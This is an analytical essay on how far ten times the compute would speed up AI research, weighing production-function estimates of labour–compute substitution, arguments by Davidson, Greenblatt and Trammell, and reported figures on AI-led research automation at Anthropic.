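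Coding assistants raise researchers' output without a matching rise in experiment compute, so the two inputs may no longer be growing together. If Kwa is right that Anthropic's researchers have become 2.8 times as productive, Greenblatt's formula predicts research 1.8 times as fast. In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two. This could be because experiments hold researchers back, but a smaller productivity gain than Kwa's would explain it just as well. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written the same month, guessed that AI had made the company's labour only about 1.55 times as fast. If labour sped up that little, a modest change in pace reveals little about how much compute limits research.

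## When human labour limits the gain from compute

A company with more chips than its researchers can use well can use the spare chips to partly make up for its shortage of researchers. For example, a program could try a thousand training settings, where a team short of chips would ask an experienced researcher to pick three. The gain from ten times the compute depends on how far chips can replace researchers in this way.

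Economists measure how easily compute can replace researchers with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same amount of research at the lowest cost will raise its compute per researcher by σ%. If σ is near zero, the company barely changes its mix because chips can't do its researchers' work.

### The production function

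The standard formula with a constant σ is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress at a given state of software, L is research labour and K is compute for experiments, all relative to today. Today's company therefore has L = K = Y = 1. The weight α belongs to labour and 1 − α to compute. (In the AI Futures Model, α was the weight of compute.)

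The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes a weighted average, and then undoes the power. If ρ = 1, the result is an ordinary average, and a chip always replaces the same amount of labour. As ρ falls, the scarcer input counts for more. At ρ = 0, where σ = 1, the formula becomes the product L^α × K^(1−α), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. They call inputs substitutes if ρ is above zero and complements if it is below.

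Doubling both inputs doubles Y, so the formula has no parallelisation penalty. Forecasters who want one apply it to the result.

### Ten times the compute with the same staff

Suppose labour and compute have equal weights (α = 0.5), the staff stays the same, and compute grows tenfold. With ρ = −0.4, compute enters the average as 10^−0.4, or 0.40, and labour as 1. The average is 0.70, and raising it to the power −2.5 gives a speed-up of 2.4.

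| ρ | σ | Twice the compute | Ten times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceilings appear because, when ρ is negative, K^ρ shrinks towards zero as K grows. That leaves only the labour term, so Y can't rise above α^(1/ρ). Near that ceiling, labour limits the company's output, and more chips add almost nothing.

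With equal weights, the table also applies when labour grows and compute stays fixed. The compute-bottleneck objection to an intelligence explosion usually concerns this case. If ρ = −0.4, even an unlimited supply of highly capable AI researchers could make software progress at most 5.7 times as fast on a fixed stock of chips. The ceiling disappears if both inputs grow together, so it matters whether extra compute also supplies the labour.

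The four values of ρ give nearly the same result when compute doubles, so we would learn almost nothing about ρ by watching a company double its chips. When compute grows tenfold, the results still differ by less than a factor of two. Forecasting an intelligence explosion involves thousandfold changes, so it requires a far more precise estimate of ρ than forecasting the effect of ten times the chips.

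If ρ is negative, cutting compute by some factor also slows research more than raising it by the same factor speeds it up. At ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, a company's research becomes 4.1 times slower with a tenth of the compute, but only 2.4 times as fast with ten times the compute. The *AI 2027* interviews were about losing compute, so the speed-up of 1.7 inferred from them should be lower. With ρ = −0.4, and compute's weight lowered to 0.15 to match the researchers' answer, ten times the compute makes research only 1.3 times as fast.

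### How much weight compute should get

Davidson's calculations give labour and compute equal weights. He argues that neither input can be close to worthless at the margin, because companies pay very high salaries for talent while their researchers keep asking for more chips. That rules out extreme weights, but it is consistent with a wide range of unequal ones.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of American spending on research and development. The other 0.3 covers physical labour and equipment in research generally. If compute had a weight of 0.3 in AI research, ten times as much compute would double the pace at ρ = 0.

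Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company buys its inputs in the cheapest mix, each input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research from 1% more of it. According to the news outlet The Information, OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. On those figures, compute's share of spending, and so its weight, is 0.59, and ten times the compute makes research 3.9 times as fast at ρ = 0. If we instead use Epoch AI's estimate of $4.5 billion for compute outside the final training runs, the weight is 0.87 and research becomes 7.3 times as fast.

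When compute grows tenfold, the speedup ranges from 2 to more than 7 across plausible weights, whereas changing ρ from 0 to −0.4 at equal weights lowers it only from 3.2 to 2.4. The weights therefore matter more than ρ for a tenfold increase, although ρ is the more famous parameter.

Spending shares may overstate the weight of compute. One forum reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make its research 1.5 times as fast and doubling its chips only 1.18 times, although the company spends more on chips. If that is roughly right, companies aren't buying the cheapest mix of researchers and chips. They may want more good researchers than they can hire at any reasonable salary, in which case labour should get more weight than its share of spending.

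### What companies bought as chips got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu looked for σ in the companies' own purchases. Between 2014 and 2024 the price of a calculation fell steeply compared with researchers' pay. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible should respond like this:

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

σ is the slope of a line through the data. If labour becomes twice as expensive relative to compute, compute per employee grows sixfold when σ is 2.58, grows by 41% when σ is 0.5, and doesn't grow when σ is zero.

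The study uses 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Eleven are for DeepMind, and the rest are for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from financial statements where those existed, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. Cloud rental rates served as the price of compute. The study had no direct figures for research compute, so it assumed a third of training compute at every company in every year, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024.

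With research compute as the input, the estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Companies responded to cheaper chips by buying so much more compute per employee that compute took a growing share of their spending, as one would expect if compute can replace labour.

Their second version assumes that experiments have to grow along with the main models, so its input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute used to train the main models. Each calculation became cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose even relative to wages. Companies still let compute's share of spending rise, which in this version suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is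 statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour and experiments are perfect complements.

With equal weights, a σ of 2.58 means ten times the compute makes research 4.6 times as fast. With a σ of zero, ten times the compute wouldn't speed it up at all, because the same staff could handle no more experiments than before.

The gap between the two versions survived every check Whitfill and Wu tried. Standard errors are in brackets.

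| Sample or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for feedback | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

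They describe the estimates as qualitatively similar throughout, but with that way of calculating prices, the elasticity of substitution is 0.89. An elasticity slightly below 1 makes labour and compute mild complements, even in the version where they are otherwise strong substitutes.

The standard errors are also too small because they leave out uncertainty about the inputs. When Whitfill and Wu simulated their uncertainty about the data, the standard errors for the main estimates grew to 0.66 and 0.42. That puts σ between about 1.3 and 3.9 in the first version and below about 0.7 in the second, so the disagreement comes from the choice of model rather than this kind of noise.

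### Weaknesses in the data

The second version assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. The regression holds training compute constant, which also holds research compute constant and leaves only headcount to vary. The σ near zero therefore comes from how many people the companies employed as prices changed. More observations of the same kind wouldn't fix this problem. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the assumption of a fixed ratio could make the estimate of σ "badly wrong".

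A reader of the paper's forum version noticed that its method put OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at around $30 million, when the company had spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. A co-author replied that the error wouldn't affect the slope as long as its size was unrelated to relative prices, though it should make everyone less certain. That is correct, but it requires the error to be stable. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 suggest that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute outside its final training runs as in them, while the paper's method assumes a third as much. Part of this difference is probably due to what each source counts as training. If the true ratio changed over the decade while chips got cheaper, both estimates of σ are wrong.

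Other readers pointed out that companies growing this fast face recruiting costs that wage figures leave out, and that large chip buyers get discounts. One author agreed that both could bias the estimate of σ, and added that σ might have changed over time. The author also agreed that better algorithms let experiments need less compute, which the first version ignores. Correcting for this should move the 2.58 closer to 1 but not below it.

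In the forum version, the authors said they would choose the near-frontier experiments model if they had to pick. They reasoned that adding training compute to a correctly specified model shouldn't change σ, but adding it had changed σ enormously. They called this logic "far from airtight", since the second model could also be wrong, and the paper doesn't choose between the two. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive. A month later *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) left the question to future research, but noted that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour.

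### Borrowing an estimate from factories

Before Whitfill and Wu's work, forecasters had to borrow σ from other industries. In a blog post that Davidson answers in his note for Forethought, Epoch AI cited an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch argued that a σ this low would make a software-driven acceleration fizzle out before efficiency improved even tenfold, but said it knew of no good estimate for AI research. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labour markets in developing countries, quotes a range of 0.5–0.7 from the same economists and cautions that it describes traditional capital, not AI.

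Davidson couldn't tell exactly how Epoch reached its conclusion, so he reconstructed the argument. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which with equal weights gives a ceiling of about six times today's pace. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's pace. He thinks ρ in AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

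One of his arguments is that studies of ρ often compare workplaces whose ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, and forecasters then apply the result to changes of many thousandfold. The worked example supports this argument, since the curves are almost indistinguishable at a factor of two. This is a reason to distrust the factory estimate, but the true ρ could be lower as easily as higher.

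Davidson also points out that σ tends to be higher in studies that cover longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that businesses at first can't do much with a large increase in one input, and later invent methods that suit the new mix. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. This argument gives less reason for optimism about a company that still depends on human researchers, who couldn't reorganise that quickly.

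Each value of ρ implies a ceiling on how much unlimited, superbly capable researchers could speed up software progress. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, which would rule out a ρ below −0.3. He also doubts any ceiling below 30, and so any ρ below −0.2. He argues that such researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn more from small ones and optimise every part of the software. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. His intuition is reasonable, but not everyone shares it. The AI Futures modellers' 90% interval for this ceiling is 2 to 201, which corresponds to a ρ between −1 and −0.13.

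Davidson adds that AI research has several routes to better software, and progress can continue if just one of them needs little compute. For instance, researchers might build better tools around a finished model while they lack the chips to test new architectures. The production function can't represent this, because it treats research as a single process that stalls when either input runs short.

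Most of these methods use thought to reduce the compute needed. A company with ten times the chips and the same people needs methods that use extra compute to replace thought, and there is less evidence about those. In the discussion beneath his note, Davidson mentioned automated searches through network designs and running every test at large scale. He also mentioned evolution, which produced intelligence through enormous amounts of trial and error with almost no thinking. So labour probably isn't a hard limit either, although evolution suggests that replacing thought with compute can be very inefficient.

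### One slow researcher named Bob

Greenblatt objected to the starting point of these calculations. His example was a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as able as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. In Bob's world, the same calculation, with labour and compute set to 1, equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers could make progress only a few times faster. That is absurd, because ordinary AI companies already make progress far more than a few times faster than Bob would. Greenblatt made the same point about compute with a world where AI companies have today's staff but their only compute is a man with an abacus.

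Davidson replied that equal weights would be wrong in Bob's world and that people there would know it. Bob couldn't use the chips he had, so nobody would pay for more, whereas real companies are eager for both chips and researchers.

The arithmetic supports Davidson. Suppose equal weights and a ρ of −0.4 are right for a company with 4,000 median researchers. Bob then supplies one 40,000th of its labour, and the same curve makes him about 7,000 times slower than the company. At Bob's position labour has 99% of the weight, and the ceiling is about 41,000 times his pace. The formula gives an absurd answer only if the company's equal weights are applied to Bob. The example does show that a ceiling of six or 30 depends on how evenly balanced labour and compute are at today's companies, which nobody has measured.

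Greenblatt's historical argument is a more serious objection to the idea that compute and research labour are strong complements. He estimated that compute for experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in the 13 years since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, while research labour had grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, such uneven growth should have left one of them nearly useless at some point.

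Running the formula backwards from today gives labour a weight of 1% in 2012, assuming equal weights now, a ρ of −0.4 and thousandfold growth in labour since then. A 1% increase in researchers would then have sped up progress by only 0.01%, which is hard to believe of a period when a few people's ideas made such a difference. Labour's weight in 2012 is 9% with a ρ of −0.2 and 24% with a ρ of −0.1.

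Another commenter disputed the inference because compute also became much cheaper relative to labour, so companies would have changed their mix unless the two inputs were perfect complements. That explains why the mix changed, but it doesn't make a 1% weight for labour in 2012 more plausible. Davidson found Greenblatt's argument against the simple formula compelling and moved further towards a ρ above −0.2.

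He thought it had less force if the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments. That number probably stayed level or fell slightly over the decade, while useful labour, discounted for quality and parallel work, grew perhaps tenfold. With a ρ of −0.4, labour's weight would then have fallen from 72% to 50%, which nothing in the field's history contradicts. Treating experiments as the input also explains why companies keep spending more on compute as chips get cheaper, since they need more compute just to run the same number of experiments.

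The dispute again depends on whether experiments must keep pace with the largest models, the question that divided Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Greenblatt doubts that they must, because a company can decide to train smaller models. In an exchange with a critic, he considered aiming for models with about a thousandth of the training compute, which he estimated would mean giving up a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. The critic agreed that this could be worthwhile if research went 100 times faster at the smaller scale. A company with human staff that gets ten times as many chips would give up far less by keeping its main models at their old size.

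### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to gauge the value of labour without a formula. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute, measured in years of running time on H100s, an Nvidia chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
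| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at today's leading companies | As today, after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the piece, guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's output in a tenth of its year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he expects AutomatedCorp to achieve at least ten times as much as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do very badly but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why extra labour stops helping much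 just at the level of human researchers.

SlowCorp also illustrates a company with too many chips for its staff. It has as much compute as NormalCorp but only about 1/260 of the working hours. If size brings neither benefits nor penalties, a miniature NormalCorp with 1/260 of both would make 1/260 of the progress. If SlowCorp makes a tenth of NormalCorp's progress, it makes 26 times as much as the miniature, with 260 times the compute and the same working hours. That implies an ε of 0.59, or a speed-up of 3.9 from ten times the compute. This estimate depends on Greenblatt's guess of a tenth and doesn't adjust for SlowCorp's weaker staff or any parallelisation penalty.

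The production function offers one explanation for the asymmetry. If NormalCorp's inputs are in balance, losing labour hurts more than gaining it helps. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to a wheat field, where a hundredth of the water ruins the crop and a hundred times as much does little good. If we count only working hours and give the inputs equal weights at NormalCorp, a ρ of −0.4 makes SlowCorp's output 59 times smaller and AutomatedCorp's only five times larger. With a ρ of −0.2 the figures are 34 and 12, and with a ρ of 0 they are 16 and 50. Someone can therefore consistently expect a disaster at SlowCorp and a modest gain at AutomatedCorp, so intuitions about SlowCorp alone can't settle the value of ρ.

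Greenblatt and Lifland reply that today's balance between labour and compute is unlikely to be special. They rely partly on the growth of compute since AlexNet, and point out that companies can't buy people who think faster. They add that slow-thinking aliens could make the same argument about their own researchers and would be wrong.

A reader commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that SlowCorp is handicapped both by having little labour and by having to use methods that other companies developed for a very different mix of labour and compute. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher, and nobody today would know how to use that many. A company from a world where labour had always been this scarce would spread its training runs over far more chips, so that they finished within a day, and would have automated much of the tuning that people now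 do by hand. The reader thought this company would still be slower than today's companies but drastically faster than SlowCorp as described, and had no idea by how much.

AutomatedCorp would hardly suffer from the second handicap, because its researchers have decades of working time to change their methods. If unsuitable methods cause much of SlowCorp's slowness, that slowness is weaker evidence about AutomatedCorp than Greenblatt and Lifland suppose.

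The same objection applies to a human-staffed company whose chips multiply tenfold overnight. NormalCorp would go from 2,500 chips per researcher to 25,000, but its researchers would still have habits and tools suited to 2,500. If the chips arrived over two years, the staff could automate more of their testing and make better use of each chip. A ρ inferred from a decade of gradual growth therefore probably overstates the gain in the first months after a sudden jump.

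## Why full automation could bring returns close to tenfold

Once AI systems do all the research, a company that increases its chips tenfold can run ten times as many AI researchers and still give each of them as much compute for experiments as before. It therefore avoids the shortage of labour that holds back a company with human staff.

The speed-up comes close to tenfold only if three conditions hold. AI systems must be able to do every research task. Ten times as many researchers running ten times as many experiments must produce ten times as much research, with little duplication. And the company must have enough of everything else it needs that more chips can't provide.

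### Ten times the researchers and ten times the experiments

Suppose the company has C units of compute for research. It spends a share s on running AI researchers and the rest on experiments, and each unit of compute runs m researchers. Labour is then L = msC, and compute for experiments is K = (1 − s)C. Putting both into the production function from the previous section gives

Y = (α(msC)^ρ + (1 − α)((1 − s)C)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

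Both terms contain C^ρ, so C can move outside the brackets:

Y = C × (α(ms)^ρ + (1 − α)(1 − s)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Ten times the compute therefore gives ten times the research effort, whatever the value of ρ. Economists call this constant returns to scale. The best value of s doesn't depend on C, so the company can keep dividing its chips in the same proportions.

The value of ρ still matters when the number of researchers grows without a matching increase in experiments. Better algorithms raise m, so the company can run more researchers on the same chips, but they don't add chips for experiments. Someone who thinks a shortage of compute would prevent a software intelligence explosion can still expect an automated company's progress to speed up almost in proportion to its number of chips.

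Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that AI researchers and experiments compete for the same compute. It argues that if the AI researchers' ideas are no better than those of the best people, a company should run no AI researchers and keep its chips for experiments. That makes sense while people supply ideas without using any chips. A company without human researchers has to use some of its compute to generate ideas, and with ten times the chips it has ten times as much compute for both ideas and experiments.

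Research effort still has to be converted into pace, because researchers who work side by side sometimes find the same thing. If pace rises with effort to the power λ, then

speed-up = 10^λ

With no parallelisation penalty, λ is 1. The table compares an automated company with a human-staffed one that has equal weights and a ρ of −0.4.

| λ | Ten times the compute, human staff | Ten times the compute, AI researchers |
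|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.0 |

A λ of 0.9 gives almost exactly the eightfold gain that the forum reader expected. A λ of 0.6 gives a fourfold gain, which matches Davidson's figure only by coincidence, because his figure was for better training alone.

### How large the penalty is

If the automated company's chips became ten times as fast instead of ten times as numerous, it would do a year's research in about five weeks. Having more chips helps less than having faster ones, and the penalty is the difference. Greenblatt guessed that having four times as many chips would speed up research as much as having chips a bit over three times as fast. That guess implies that λ is about 0.8 and that ten times the compute would make research about six times as fast.

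Davidson and Houlden assume a heavier penalty. Their exponents of 0.3 for the number of copies and 0.5 for thinking speed imply a λ of 0.6. If the same penalty applies to experiments, ten times the compute makes research 4 times as fast. If it applies only to researchers, the speed-up is 10^(0.3 + 0.5), or 6.3. The right figure is probably in between, because two researchers who have the same idea will also waste compute by testing it twice, but a larger test of a single idea duplicates nothing.

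The AI Futures Model's defaults give a similar result. If experiment compute and coding labour both grow tenfold, research becomes 3.9 times as fast, compared with 2.5 times when only compute grows. This calculation holds research taste constant, so it leaves out any gain from smarter models.

These exponents are all judgements, and none of the central values reaches 0.9. A forecaster who expects returns close to tenfold has to assume that parallel work wastes very little or find another source of gain. The best candidate is a smarter model, which the company can train with its extra chips.

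### More copies, faster copies or smarter ones

The simplest way to turn chips into labour is to run more copies of the same model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* criticises the usual assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Full automation weakens this criticism because, by definition, every copy can do every task people used to do. But if the remaining problems are too hard for the current model, more copies won't help much.

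The company could also make each copy think faster. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, guesses that AI researchers will work about 50 times as fast as people at the point of full automation. He multiplies a factor of 3 for working all hours, 5 for raw speed, 2 for better coordination, and another 2 for varying the compute spent on each step and handing some work to a cheaper, faster model. The product is 60, which he rounds down to 50.

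Extra chips would mostly add to raw speed. With Davidson and Houlden's exponents, running ten times as many copies doubles the pace of research, and so does making each copy four times as fast. Greenblatt estimated that four times the compute at least doubles the speed of a single answer, so ten times the compute should make it at least 3.2 times as fast. On these figures, using the chips to run each copy faster would speed up research about as much as using them to run more copies.

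A smarter model improves every copy without adding duplicated work. In Greenblatt's analysis, a tenfold increase in effective compute gives three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a rise in skill equivalent to moving up twentyfold in professional rank. He guesses that an automated company's software progress in its first year would be equivalent to six of these tenfold increases.

| | At full automation | After six tenfold steps |
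|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Thinking speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent human researchers (copies × speed) | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Skill in AI research | About the tenth-best person | Seven factors of ten in rank above the best person |

The figures are rounded, since tripling the number of copies six times gives 729 times as many, not 1,000. After one step, the company would have 60,000 copies running at about 62 times human speed, each as good as the best person from two Earths. Total labour would grow only 3.75-fold, and the rest of the gain would come from greater skill.

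Greenblatt suspects that rank understates progress beyond the human range. He prefers to measure skill in standard deviations within a profession, and guesses that each tenfold step adds about 1.2. In a profession of two million people, the best person is roughly five standard deviations above the median. Six steps would take the AI researchers about six standard deviations beyond the best human, which is more than the distance from the median to the best.

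Greenblatt bases the 1.2 partly on exams. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5, with gains from 0.5 on the SAT to 1.9 on AP calculus, and he estimates that it had 10–30 times the effective compute. Comparisons with human brain size and with the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggest two or more standard deviations per step. Exams are a poor guide to research skill, and Greenblatt calls the whole analysis speculative. He adds that the best researchers at AI companies achieve far more than the median ones, so extra skill should keep helping for a while, but that the benefit could end not far beyond the human range.

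Greenblatt later clarified that his estimates are for better algorithms rather than more chips, and for the period after full automation, when he expects somewhat higher returns than today. Some new algorithms make models cheaper or faster but not smarter, so a company that improves its algorithms tends to get models that are cheaper, faster and smarter. Training on ten times the chips with the same algorithms produces a model that needs about three times as much compute to run, he estimates, so ten times the inference compute would run only about three times as many copies of the new model.

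Davidson's check against human researchers implied that the gain in model quality from ten times the effective compute would still make research 2.2 times as fast. The table combines this figure with Davidson and Houlden's exponents and ten times the compute for experiments, at ρ = 0.

| What the company runs | Speed-up if experiments also suffer the penalty | Speed-up if they don't |
|---|---|---|
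| Ten times as many copies of the old model | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| About three times as many copies of the smarter model | 6.2 | 9.8 |

A company can therefore come close to a tenfold speed-up even with a λ of 0.6. With a λ of 0.9 for both researchers and experiments, the smarter model raises the speed-up past tenfold, to 10.4. These results depend heavily on the figure of 2.2, which comes from a small survey and Greenblatt's guess about rank. They also apply only after the larger training run has finished.

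### A limit on parallel work

So far λ has been a constant, so each tenfold increase in chips speeds up research by the same factor. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't continue indefinitely.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, starts by explaining that economists expect constant returns in manufacturing because a manufacturer that doubles all its inputs can at least do the same thing twice and make twice as many goods. But a laboratory that does the same research twice has still made only one discovery, so extra researchers help only if the laboratory can give them different work to do at the same time and then combine the results.

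He calls the means of doing this parallelisation technology. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that a project can use more compute at once. In his model, effective research input is the smaller of the raw input and the amount that current parallelisation technology can handle. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. With today's tools, no number of engineers could do this within ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements in several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test more ideas at once and so raise the limit.

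How much ten times the chips speeds up a company's research depends on how close the company already is to its limit. If its tools can use at most three times its present research input, the speed-up is only 3^λ, which is 2.7 at λ = 0.9 and 1.9 at λ = 0.6. The extra chips beyond that limit add nothing until the tools improve. If the limit is more than ten times the present input, the speed-up is 10^λ, as before.

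Trammell expects a limit partly because some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. The other reason is that a million AI researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on which directions to pursue.

Automation should make coordination much easier. New copies of an AI can start with everything their predecessors knew, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell therefore thinks the switch from people to AI could raise the limit a lot in one jump. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make their AI researchers more varied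 than a human team, but he says today's are much less varied.

He is mainly concerned with the long run. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the usual forecasts of an intelligence explosion hold. If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, the explosion takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration.

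The objection is stronger against a thousandfold increase in researchers than against a tenfold one, but automation alone could bring an increase close to a thousandfold. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, it multiplies research labour by 900, so the company might reach its limit before it gets any more chips. Nobody knows where that limit is. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. That would show when additional agents start mostly repeating each other's work.

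A company that has reached the limit on useful copies can still use new chips to train a smarter model or make its existing copies faster. Trammell includes smarter copies among the ways automated research could speed up without more researchers. The 2.2-fold gain from better quality doesn't require more copies, so it should remain even if extra copies are useless. Faster thinking also avoids duplicated work, but it won't help a researcher who is waiting for an experiment to finish.

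Training a better model also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI and the better research that the next model does as a result. When research is fast enough, this delay limits how quickly gains can build on one another. For example, if each gain leads to one twice as large after a six-month development cycle, gains can't grow faster than twofold every six months. Ten times the compute raises that limit only if it shortens the cycle.

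### How much of the research AI systems do now

Automating almost all research tasks can give much smaller returns than automating all of them. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI systems can do some share of the tasks and people have to do the rest. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. The table shows how much research effort rises under the model's formula when a company runs ten times as many AI researchers with the same human staff.

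| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour starts at 10 times human labour | AI labour starts at 100 times human labour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 9.9 |

The formula behind these figures leaves out the parallelisation penalty and any shortage of compute for experiments. The last row falls short of ten because the human staff doesn't grow. At 90%, the remaining tasks hold the company back more as it adds AI labour. A company could therefore pass Greenblatt's test for full automation, by losing almost no speed without its staff, and still be held back by its last few people once it has ten times as many chips.

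Companies have begun to publish figures on automation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from below 1% in February (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

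Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how the company does each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The index therefore relies on Claude's assessment of its own role. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. This is far short of full automation, and adding chips doesn't add supervisors. If supervising a task takes a tenth of the time that doing it used to take, the same staff can complete at most ten times as many tasks. Anthropic already has this problem with code review, which The Decoder reports has become a new bottleneck.

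The pace of progress also suggests that full automation is some way off. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation at the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. Taken at face value, that means AI had made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's eightfold gain in software progress from full automation would make overall progress 4.5 times as fast.

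Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the 1.9 figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tasks have clear right answers, so they may not represent messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which makes the 80% hard for others to check. Staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but those answers came from informal polls and interviews.

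Automation could still advance quickly. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, and saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

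People still decide which problems to work on and when to give up on an approach. According to a gentic.news summary of Anthropic's June 2026 account, the company compared its models' choice of the next step in a research session with a person's. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a smaller decision than choosing the problem, and there is little public evidence on how well AI systems choose problems. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and rarely cover coming up with research ideas or deciding which to pursue.

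## Real-world feedback and other things compute cannot buy

Some parts of AI research take the same time however many chips a company owns. To learn whether people still like a new assistant after a month, a company has to wait a month. Such delays limit the speedup from extra compute, even if AI systems do all the research and lose no efficiency by working in parallel.

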